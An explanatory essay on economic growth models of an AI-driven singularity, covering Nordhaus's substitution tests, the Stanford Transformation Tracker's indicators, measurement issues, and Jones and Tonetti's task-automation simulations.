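Nordhaus's version has two goods, information and handicrafts. Suppose each starts with half of all spending, and productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Consumption initially grows by 5% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is 0.5, information's share of spending falls to 27% within 20 years and consumption growth falls to 2.7%, then continues toward zero. If the elasticity is 1.25, the share rises to 62% and growth rises to 6.2%, then continues toward 10%.

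To see which case fits the United States, Nordhaus used official data on up to 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. He tested whether categories took a larger or smaller share of spending as their relative prices rose. A positive coefficient on relative price means a larger share, which is the cost disease. The elasticity of substitution is approximately one minus the coefficient.

| Period | Coefficient | Implied elasticity | Statistically significant at 5%? |
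|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–2012 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Yes, barely |
| All sub-periods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 | No |

The cost disease appears over the long run, but much of the evidence comes from the two decades after the Second World War. Since 1990 the estimate has had the sign that faster growth would require, though this could easily be chance. The method also assumes that the things people buy more of as they get richer don't systematically become more expensive. If that is wrong, as it may be for health care, the effect of rising incomes will look like weak substitution in the regression.

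The evidence from information goods is also inconclusive. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by about 21% a year and its share of spending rose. Video equipment's share fell, even though its relative price dropped by 11% a year. Internet services gained the most share, but cheaper service can't fully explain that rise because households were getting connected for the first time.

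Nordhaus estimates that the overall drag on consumption growth is only about 0.1 percentage points a year. It is small because the shares of fast-improving and slow-improving industries have barely changed in recent decades.

Consumer demand alone can't make growth accelerate without limit, because consumption growth is an average of the goods' growth rates and can't exceed the fastest of them. Consumption growth could still pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year if the cheap good improved fast enough. If it improved 30% a year, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a starting share of 2%, that would take about 60 years.

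### Whether past estimates apply to AI

Nearly all of these estimates describe machines that needed people to run them. Nordhaus uses aircraft to show how machines that run without people differ. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one, the sort of change that past technology brought, doubles output per pilot, while removing the last pilot makes it infinite. In the standard production function, the elasticity can be above one only if production can continue, however inefficiently, with nobody working. If the elasticity is one or less, output falls to zero without labour.

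Models of AI handle the lack of direct evidence in different ways. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, starts from a historical range of 0.45 to 0.87 and uses the equivalent of 0.6. It rules out values above one, so labour inputs always remain complements. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of developing economies, notes that past estimates concern traditional capital and that none exist for AI in Latin America, so it tests values from 0.8 to 1.6. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that an economy-wide elasticity may be a poor guide to how AI replaces labour in a particular industry or firm.

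The economy-wide elasticity can also change even if each machine does its job exactly as well as before. It already exceeds the elasticity between tasks, because firms can automate new tasks when wages rise. It should rise further as computers and software become a larger share of capital, if they are better substitutes for labour than buildings are.

Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which the economy-wide figure would be misleading. Suppose machines can build machines without help, but making consumer goods still requires people, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one. Capital then grows quickly, and consumption grows at a fixed fraction of that rate. If the fraction is a third, 60% annual growth in capital produces 20% annual growth in consumption, while labour's share of income in the consumer-goods sector stays constant. They treat this as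 a special case because the elasticity must be exactly one, but it is a good reason to look separately at the industries that make chips, robots and power stations.

The most direct evidence would come from firms' spending. Suppose a firm spends $10 on AI for every $90 on wages, and AI then halves in price relative to wages. AI's share of the spending rises from 10% to about 18% if the elasticity of substitution is 2, but falls to about 7% if it is 0.5, even though the firm uses more AI.

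A few years of growth in AI's share of income would not show that it easily replaces other inputs, because spending on any new technology grows while firms are still adopting it. The share going to computers rose in the late 1990s but fell after 2000. A better test would compare similar firms that faced different AI prices. Firm-level research has begun on older technology. Aum and Shin, cited by Jerbashian, found that in South Korean firms software replaces labour while computer equipment complements it. If AI behaves like software in that study, past estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour are too low for AI.

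## Reading economic data for signs of acceleration

Economists can also date a singularity from trends in economic data. If an economy is heading for the kind of singularity that Nordhaus modelled, certain statistics should already be moving in a particular direction. For each one that is, an economist can extrapolate the trend to estimate when it will reach the level at which growth takes off in the model. This method does not require a saving rate or a rate of technical improvement. When Nordhaus applied it to the United States, he got a date of about 2100.

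### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus changed his list of tests as he revised the paper. He began with six in 2015, which are summarised in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the 2017 revision he dropped two of them, rapidly falling capital prices and accelerating wages, and added the elasticity of substitution and a check for mismeasured productivity. The 2021 article keeps the 2017 list.

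| Sign of an approaching singularity | Version | American evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | 2015 and later | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | 2015 and later | Up by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, about 2100 |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | 2015 and later | Fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
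| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | 2015 and later | Rising slowly since 1960 | Positive, more than a century away |
| Capital becomes cheap | 2015 only | Prices falling slowly, except for computers | Negative |
| Wage growth rises | 2015 only | Down from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% in 2000–2013 | Negative |
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above one | 2017 and later | Close to one | Ambiguous |
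| Productivity accelerates outside the computer industry | 2017 and later | No general acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

The new list is slightly more favorable to a singularity, since an ambiguous result replaced a negative one, but the same two tests pass in every version. The wage test was also doubtful from the start, because in Nordhaus's own analysis wages accelerate only if people keep some advantage over machines.

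The productivity result is the most damaging to the singularity hypothesis, because a singularity consists of faster growth. In Nordhaus's figures, which go back to 1890, total factor productivity growth rose until the middle of the twentieth century and then fell. Faster productivity growth would have been weaker evidence for a singularity than this slowdown is against one, because, as Nordhaus pointed out, productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to computers.

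The capital-output test also failed. Capital as a whole fell relative to output in every period, by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2% in the 1990s and 0.2% after that. Information-processing equipment rose relative to output, as the model requires, but the rate slowed from 6.4% a year in the first period to 5.5% in the second and 3.9% in the third. In the model, computers accumulate fast enough to raise the ratio of total capital to output, but in the data they were still too small a part of total capital to do so.

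### How the trends lead to 2100

Nordhaus measured capital's share as all income other than pay for labour. In 2015 it was roughly 40% of American national income, and it had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. At 0.47 points a year, the share would take 85 years to rise the remaining 40 points, reaching 80% in 2100.

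Nordhaus added a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years of data the trend comes from. (His summary table puts the singularity 100 years from 2017, plus or minus 20, which is somewhat later.) The margin is too narrow, because the trends he estimated from other starting years imply dates that are centuries apart. The table below assumes a share of 40% in 2015 for both the whole economy and non-farm business.

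| Trend estimated from | Whole economy, points a year | Share reaches 80% | Non-farm business, points a year | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 0.03 | In over 1,300 years | −0.04 | Never |
| 1990 | 0.19 | About 2225 | 0.21 | About 2205 |
| 2000 | 0.47 | About 2100 | 0.42 | About 2110 |

The date of 2100 therefore depends on 15 years of data, which Nordhaus extended 85 years into the future. He called the exercise "primitive" and did it to give some perspective on how far away a singularity might be.

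In the model, the rise in capital's share speeds up. When the full model is run with an elasticity of 1.25, the share starts at 35% and at first rises by 0.59 points a year. At that rate it would reach 80% after 76 years, but in the model it takes 59. If the United States were on Nordhaus's path, a straight-line estimate of 2100 would therefore be too late.

The American economy probably isn't on the model's path. By the time capital's share reaches 40% in that run, output is growing by more than 5% a year, whereas American output per person has grown by about 2% a year. Capital's share looks like the early part of that path but the growth rate doesn't, which suggests that something other than fast-improving machines has been raising the share.

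The statistic also covers income from every kind of capital, including houses and oil wells, while the model includes only information capital. The studies of computers and software found that information capital's share of income has been close to flat.

The second positive test does use information capital, but as a share of the capital stock. Nordhaus projected this share at its 1960–2012 growth rate and found that it would not reach 80% within a century. In his figures, information-processing equipment and software together rose from 1.8% of private fixed assets in 1960 to 5.3% in 2012, or 2.1% growth a year. A rough reconstruction of his projection from these figures puts the 80% date around 2143, and adding research and other intellectual property delays it by only six years.

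Almost all of that rise came before 1990, though. Equipment and software made up 5.2% of the total in 1990, and the growth of software since then had barely offset the decline of equipment. If the trend from 1990 to 2012 continued, the date would be thousands of years away. Nordhaus also took the 80% mark from capital's share of income, and it does not follow from the model that growth takes off when information capital reaches 80% of the capital stock.

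### The Stanford tracker

Nordhaus hoped that his tests would let people keep a "running scoreboard". In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), a research group led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, launched one called the Takeoff Tracker, which it soon renamed the Transformation Tracker. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey of growth models, is on the team. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 American indicators and updates them monthly.

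The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because nobody can produce timely, consistent estimates of it. It also dropped productivity missing from the official accounts because no one regularly publishes figures for it, but hopes to restore that test using its own project on the benefits that GDP leaves out.

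The third test the lab dropped was the capital-output ratio. Nordhaus expected this ratio to rise on the way to a singularity. The lab thinks it might rise for a while, if some kinds of machines multiply before they can do enough of the work to raise output much, but expects it to fall eventually because each unit of capital would produce more and more.

Most of this disagreement comes from how one counts machines. In the example from Nordhaus's growth equation, the capital stock grows by 3% a year, its efficiency improves by 10% and output grows by 4.55%. If a computer that is twice as fast counts as two, capital grows by 13% a year and the ratio of capital to output rises by about 8.5% a year. If it counts as one, capital grows by 3% and the ratio falls by about 1.5% a year. Nordhaus had the first measure in mind and used official figures that correct for quality, so his negative result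 holds for that measure. But official corrections for quality are incomplete, and the ratio is a poor warning signal because its expected direction depends on them.

In place of the dropped tests, the lab added measures of output, labour productivity, real interest rates (which should rise if people expect to be much richer) and energy. It also added a new measure of capital's share of a product's price, which counts capital income at every stage of the supply chain. For example, if a robot sells for $100, its maker might pay $30 in wages, keep $30 as income from its own capital and spend $40 on parts. If half of what the parts maker earns goes to capital, capital's share of the robot is $30 plus $20, or 50%. If this share reached 100% for some product, machines would be making it without paid labour at any stage. The lab calculates the share for electronics and for whichever industry has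 the highest share.

If machines began building machines unaided while the rest of the economy still depended on people, this measure would show it, though the national figure could miss it. So far the measure does not support the idea. The share is flat or slightly falling in electronics, and the highest share in any industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century.

### How the tracker rates an indicator

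For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and measures how far the indicator usually strays from the line and for how long. It then simulates thousands of possible values for the years after 2019, refitting the trend each time to allow for error in the trend itself. Finally, it compares the average of the past year's data with the simulated values. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. An average between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

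Shares can't go above 100%, so the lab first converts each share p to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper limit.

The choice of baseline matters most. The simulations assume that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator then hovered around its 2010 level. A share that has risen by 0.3 points every year since 1997 would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. If it normally strays from its trend by only a point or two, the tracker rates it as strong evidence, even though its rise has not accelerated. The lab chose this baseline deliberately, because it wanted a continuing rise to count as evidence and wanted indicators that had been falling to recover before they counted.

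These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private non-residential fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of non-residential equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity; growth in energy consumption; the two supply-chain measures of capital's share |
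| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Six of the 12 indicators rate mild or strong, and none rates contradictory. If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three would be expected in each group by chance. The results lean towards transformation, but several indicators overlap, and the baseline favours anything that was already rising.

Both strong ratings have this weakness. The lab notes that each indicator continues its historical upward trend, so neither shows a break that began with modern AI. The mild rating for information-processing equipment is more informative. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the lab's research note, shows that the equipment's share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since climbed back to where it was in the early 2000s. This reverses the decline that Nordhaus saw in his last years of data, as heavy spending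 on computing would be expected to do. The share is still far below 80% of all capital.

Small movements can also change a rating. The tracker's June version had three mild ratings and seven neutral ones. The rating for real interest rates then moved from neutral to mild, although the lab still described them as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. The lab revised its research note on 10 August, but the note still gives the earlier count because its ratings are from May. The lab has promised a working paper that explains the method further.

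The tracker shows only whether an indicator is unusually high. It doesn't extend its two strong trends to estimate a date, as Nordhaus's method would. This avoids the weakest step in his method, but it doesn't show how far away a singularity would be if the trends continued.

### Other reasons for a rising capital share

Capital's share of income is the most important of these indicators, because Nordhaus's date depends on it and it is one of the two rated strong in the tracker. It would rise if machines replaced workers, but several other things would also raise it.

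Housing is one possible explanation for the rise in capital's share of income. The national figure includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, so capital's share rises when housing gets more expensive, even if no machines replace workers. Matthew Rognlie, whose work Nordhaus cites, attributed a large part of the increase to housing. Housing can't explain all of it, because capital's share in non-farm business, which excludes owner-occupied homes, rose nearly as fast after 2000.

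Measurement is another problem. Nordhaus counted everything left over after labour's pay as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, much of which is really pay for their work. If more people work for themselves, or if equipment wears out faster, the measured share can rise while the true return to capital stays the same. Nordhaus therefore treated his figure for the rise as an upper bound, which makes 2100 closer to an early date than a central one, at least if the past trend is the only guide.

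Weak competition can also raise capital's share of income. A company with few rivals can charge high prices and earn large profits, which the statistics count as capital income, even though more machines would not raise its output any faster.

Nordhaus acknowledged that he had no good explanation for the rise in capital's share and that only further research could connect it with computers. Researchers could check whether the share has risen most in the industries that bought the most computing relative to their wage bills. An equally large rise in industries that bought little computing would suggest other causes.

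### A change without warning

Nordhaus thought that people would have plenty of warning before a singularity, and in his model the acceleration would be easy to see in economic statistics. In the run with an elasticity of 1.25, growth passes 10% a year in about year 35, when capital's share is close to 60%, and takes another 22 years to pass 20%.

That reassurance depends on assuming that the elasticity is constant. In Trammell and Korinek's example of an economy where robots have not yet been built, the rise in the capital share that Nordhaus tests for would not appear until the year it was too late to serve as a warning. Of the tracker's indicators, only the real interest rate might move earlier, and only if investors expected the change.

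One commenter in the forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper had reservations about his method because it relies on a small amount of fairly recent data and a very particular model of technical change. The commenter still took the two main findings, that productivity wasn't accelerating and that the positive trends would take a century or more, as evidence against an early singularity. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, the commenter would have put the probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, with a meaningful chance of one soon.

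Slow trends seem to lower the probability of a gradual singularity in the next few decades, because a gradual one should already have left traces. They lower the probability of a sudden one much less. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, the full version of Davidson's report, applies the same logic to world output. A strong reason to expect 3% growth until 2100 would rule out explosive growth this century, but Davidson finds that economic considerations don't provide one.

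### Output that the statistics miss

Some technologists doubt the statistics. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said in 2015 that productivity was exploding in Silicon Valley and that economists had no good way to measure it. A free app adds nothing to GDP when someone downloads it, however useful it is. If statisticians record a phone's price but miss improvements in its quality, real output appears to grow more slowly than it does.

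Nordhaus agreed that this happens and tried to estimate how much it matters. One of his examples is the camera in an iPhone 6, which cost about $20 to make and took pictures as good as those of a separate camera costing $100 to $200. Varian estimated that the number of photos taken worldwide had risen 20-fold. Nordhaus put the uncounted benefit at roughly $25 billion a year in 2015, about a tenth of what American consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. An error of that size is serious for one industry but amounts to less than 0.2% of the American economy.

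He then divided information technology by buyer. In 2002, businesses bought 77% of it and consumers 23%. Errors in measuring what businesses buy have little effect on the national total. If an airline gets better software than the statistics record and fills more seats, the extra passengers still count as output, and the gain appears as higher productivity in airlines. Growth can go uncounted in the national total only when consumers buy the technology, and their purchases of it were about 2.5% of GDP.

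Nordhaus supposed that statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these consumer products by 10% a year, which he thought was surely the upper limit, and concluded that national productivity growth would be too low by 0.025% a year. That figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point. A tenth of 2.5% is 0.25%, and the same method gives his own figure of 0.05% for a smaller error in telecommunications. An error of 0.25 percentage points a year is large compared with measured TFP growth of only 1.0%. Correcting it would make the productivity slowdown smaller but would not turn it into an acceleration.

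Nordhaus's last test was for hidden progress outside the computer industry. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that use them would seem to get more output from the same inputs, so their measured productivity should accelerate. Between 1987 and 2014, productivity grew fastest in computers and electronics, at about 8% a year, but that growth slowed from 11.0% before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards. Air transport was second, at 2.7%. Productivity growth did speed up after 2000 in some industries, including data processing, but it also sped up in oil and gas extraction, and he found no pattern.

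The test works best for industries whose output is easy to count, such as steel or corn. Nordhaus warned that it is weaker in finance and health care, where output is hard to measure. This matters more for AI than it did for earlier computers, because so much of AI's use is in offices, where a better legal opinion or diagnosis may look the same in the accounts as a worse one.

Even so, mismeasurement could hardly hide a singularity as large as the one Nordhaus defined. If true growth were 20% a year and measured growth were 2%, the statistics would have to omit new output worth 18% of GDP every year. In today's American economy of about $31 trillion, that is more than $5 trillion of uncounted benefits in the first year alone, over 200 times his estimate for cameras. Mismeasurement could hide a rise in growth from 2% to 2.5%, the sort of change economists now argue about.

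### Whether AI has raised American productivity yet

In 2026 economists and investors were still arguing about how much AI had raised American productivity. The Stanford tracker rates growth in both TFP and output per hour as neutral, with no break from recent levels. In the tracker's June version, Trammell wrote that economy-wide data still showed little sign of rapid automation.

Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, also sees no AI boom in the productivity data and expects none until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. This explains the lack of a boom in GDP better than the lack of one in productivity. A company that makes the same products with fewer people adds nothing to GDP unless those people find other work, but its output per hour rises at once. If cost-cutting with AI were already widespread, it should appear first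 in labour productivity.

Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks the biggest economic transformation in history could barely register in the statistics (Khanna 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*). He may be right about services that consumers get free. But the gains from AI that businesses buy should eventually reach the productivity figures, as in Nordhaus's airline example, at least where output is measured well.

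The effect may also be too small to detect so far. Suppose productivity growth normally strays from its average by about one percentage point in a year. It would then have to be 0.84 points above average to reach the tracker's 80th percentile, and 1.64 points above to reach the 95th. The mild AI scenario from the beginning, which adds 0.68% a year to output for ten years, would most likely leave the indicator at neutral throughout. A neutral rating is therefore only weak evidence against a modest contribution from AI, though it is good evidence against explosive growth today.

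Conversely, one or two years of faster productivity growth would not identify AI as the cause, because productivity growth also rises after recessions and during investment booms of any kind. More detailed data can help identify the cause. The Stanford lab also follows payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. Among workers of all ages, employment grew in both groups of occupations, by 1.1% and 2.0% a year respectively.

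These figures are consistent with AI doing work that junior staff used to do, but researchers dispute the cause. Lambert and Schindler, whose study the lab cites, found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Even if AI is the whole cause, workers of that age were only 7.4% of employment in the lab's sample, so the change would barely show in national figures.

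Less than two weeks after those July ratings, the tracker's director helped to organise a public warning. *We Must Act Now* (2026), which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced on 13 July, says that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The two positions are compatible because the tracker measures effects that have already reached the economy and deliberately leaves out early, speculative signals, while the signatories base their concern on how quickly AI's abilities are improving. Anton Korinek, another organiser, argued that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, compared with the decades they had for steam, electricity and computers.

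## Allowing for tasks that are hard to automate

Other economists replace Nordhaus's single elasticity with a list of tasks, each done by a machine or a person. If production requires a task that only people can do, that task holds back output however cheap the other tasks become, a limit that the single elasticity hides. Economists call such tasks weak links. Their usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

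### The task model

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early task model of automation in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated AI as perhaps the next phase of 150 years of automation, with self-driving cars and AI radiology reports following autopilots and MRI machines. Their model can explain why capital's share of income stayed fairly steady over that period, because automating more tasks raised the share while falling prices for tasks already automated lowered it. They concluded that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

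Charles Jones, one of those three, has since fitted a richer version to American data with Christopher Tonetti, a colleague at Stanford. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output is

Y = Z × (sum over all tasks of α_i Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done, α_i is the task's importance, Z is general efficiency and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ below one, so the tasks are complements. Within a task, though, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $40 an hour and does 100 units of a task, and a worker costs $30 and does 60. The machine costs 40 cents a unit and the worker 50, so the firm automates. If the worker cost $20 an hour, or 33 cents a unit, the firm would keep the worker. Tasks therefore pass to machines as machines improve and wages rise, and the model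 assumes that they never pass back.

The model's list of tasks is fixed, and new ways of working enter it as new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. When tasks are complements, adding one to the list could lower output, because production would then require one more task.

The economy-wide elasticity between capital and labour is higher than σ because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, so estimates of it give an upper limit for σ. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, at the low end of those estimates. Other models of AI and growth typically use 0.5 to 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

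The two elasticities can differ widely. In one of the futures that Jones and Tonetti simulate, automation continues for ever, yet capital's share of income settles at a constant level, as it would with an elasticity of exactly one. An economy whose tasks are strong complements can therefore look, as a whole, like one on the border between complements and substitutes.

### What infinite productivity would be worth

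The model gives a simple formula for the most that AI could add by taking over a particular set of tasks. It divides all tasks into two groups, one that AI makes infinitely productive and one that stays as it is. The first group earns a share s of income today.

Raising output to the power (σ − 1)/σ turns the production function into a sum of two terms, one for each group. The terms make up fractions s and 1 − s of the sum. Because σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so when the amount of work in the first group goes to infinity, its term goes to zero. What remains is 1 − s of the original sum:

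(new Y / old Y)^((σ − 1)/σ) = 1 − s

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The exponent in the second line is 0.43 when σ is 0.3 and 1 when σ is 0.5, and it goes to infinity as σ approaches 1. The table applies the formula to three sets of tasks.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | +0.9% | +2% | +3% | +6% | +20% |
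| Cognitive work (one third of income) | +19% | +50% | +84% | 3.4 times | 38 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 89 times | 8,000 times | 512 billion times |

The cognitive case assumes that productivity becomes infinite in every task that a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so these tasks make up about a third of the economy. Their March 2026 draft prints the gain as 18%, but the formula gives 19%. The journal version of Jones's essay on AI and the economic future also gives 19%, as summarised in Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor. If AI delivered this gain over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, and over twenty years about 0.9, neither of which is close to a singularity.

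Actual estimates for the next decade are smaller still, because they assume far less than infinite productivity. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year.

The 19% also depends on what happens to the cognitive workers. The formula holds the amount of every other kind of work constant, as if these people stopped working. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the labour available for those jobs would double and, with σ at 0.3, output would rise by 48%. That is too optimistic for a software engineer who has to become an electrician, but workers changing jobs would surely produce some of the extra gain. A fair reading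 of the static exercise is a one-time rise of between 19% and 48% in the level of output.

The gain in the last row of the table is huge but still finite. Jones describes a chain in which 17 of 20 links become infinitely strong. If all the links earn equal income and σ is 0.3, output rises to 2.3 times its old level. Making an eighteenth link infinitely strong raises output to 2.7 times the old level, a nineteenth raises it to 3.6 times, and the twentieth makes it infinite. Most of the effect of full automation comes from the last few tasks, so predicting the date of a singularity in this model amounts to predicting when those tasks will be automated.

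Even 3.6 times may be too high, because the formula calls for a share of income and the last row uses a share of tasks, which can be very different. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did 81% of the tasks in American private business in 2023, but capital earned only 42% of the income because scarce tasks are expensive. If the last 5% of tasks earned 20% of income, making all the others infinitely productive would only double output.

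### Automation in past growth

To project the model forward, Jones and Tonetti first measured how much automation contributed to growth in the past. In one sense it contributed nothing. A firm hands a task to a machine at the point where the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better quickly and the worker would not have. Growth in total factor productivity is then

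TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × machines' lead

The baseline is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, plus any general gains in efficiency. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, the numbers were roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

The baseline of about zero is less harsh on people than it seems, because the official figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti guess that, without a computer, a graduate today would be only slightly better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950.

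Machines led by at least 3 percentage points a year in every industry studied, including 3.2 points in agriculture, 5.5 in motor vehicles and 9.5 in computers. These figures are lower limits, and they depend on the assumption that firms mostly automate the tasks that take the most labour first. The usual support for this assumption is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Chess and mathematics are easy for machines but hard for people, while walking is hard for machines but easy for people because of millions of years of evolution. So machines tend to take over the tasks that people do slowly.

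Jones and Tonetti also find that the measured efficiency of capital has fallen by 1.0% a year since 1950, which fits Young's suggestion that automation spreads capital over more tasks. Automation has the opposite effect on labour. The share of tasks left to people fell from 67% to 19%, so each of those tasks got about 3.5 times as large a part of the workforce. If σ is 0.3 and people are equally good at every task, this alone makes labour as a whole about six times as effective.

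Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. This would have removed 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Machines would have become very good at a third of the work, making that third nearly free, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed half of later productivity growth in retail and software, but only a fifth in the computer industry. These losses are smaller partly because the freeze starts later and its effects build up over time.

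### An AI system as the source of the data

Official statistics record output, capital, labour and wages, but not the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti got that share from Deep Research, a tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. They had considered hiring research assistants, but the job would have been enormous and the assistants might have applied different standards.

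For each industry, the system listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how much of each task machines did in various years. By a simple average, the automated share for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These shares imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In computers and electronics the rate was 4.2%.

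The table shows how much the results for private business depend on σ and on this rate.

| Assumption | Machines' lead, points a year | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (σ = 0.3) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Automation rate half as high | 0.1 | Not given |

A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. The elasticity changes the size of the result but not its direction. The automation rate matters more, because if the AI system overestimated it by a factor of two, the machines' lead almost disappears, and in software it turns negative.

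The estimate is quite possibly too high. The instructions that Jones and Tonetti printed, for motor vehicles, cover only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. This leaves out newer work, much of which people probably do. In a disclaimer at the start of the paper's January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. In the March version, they dropped the disclaimer but promised to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

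### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Society spends part of its output on research, new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They call this a flywheel. It speeds up growth, but because of the weak links, each round adds less than it would if the remaining human tasks were less important.

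They run the model for a slow case and a fast case. In the slow case, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines throughout the economy improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the fast case, the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, and the gap is 9.5 percentage points a year.

In the slow case, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast case, it passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed with each version. The table gives income per person relative to a path of constant growth.

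| Version | Slow case, 2040 | Slow case, 2060 | Fast case, 2040 | Fast case, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | +4% | +19% | No fast case | No fast case |
| March 2026 draft | +3% | +13% | 2.4 times | 7.4 times |
| May 2026 lecture | +4% | +15% | 3.2 times | 23.5 times |

Other details also changed between versions. An early draft, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, used an elasticity of 0.5 in the cognitive example and got a gain of 50% instead of 19%. The January version put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, not 3, and found that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later productivity growth. The March version added the fast case. In the May lecture, Jones renamed it "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raised its growth to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. The slow case changed little, to 2.6% growth by 2075.

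Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point when growth passes 20% a year, which in the fast case happens before income becomes infinite. Interpolation between the published figures puts that point around 2050 in the March version and around 2045 in the May one. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4% a year, twice what the American economy has achieved. The economy of 2026 is not on that path. If it joined the March version's path now, both dates would be about six years later, with 20% growth in the mid-2050s and infinite income in the mid-2060s.

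The slow case gives a much later and uncertain date. In *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde summarises a version from a February 2026 talk, in which income becomes infinite after about two centuries if machines eventually do everything.

### Whether machines ever do the last tasks

The distant future in the model depends on the hardest tasks, and Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

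Some tasks may always need people. Work that will probably need them for at least several decades includes helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If even 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth rises for a long time and then falls to the rate at which people get better at these tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. Capital's share of income falls to zero and workers earn nearly everything, because everything that machines do becomes almost free. In this case there may never be a singularity, although people end up far richer than today.

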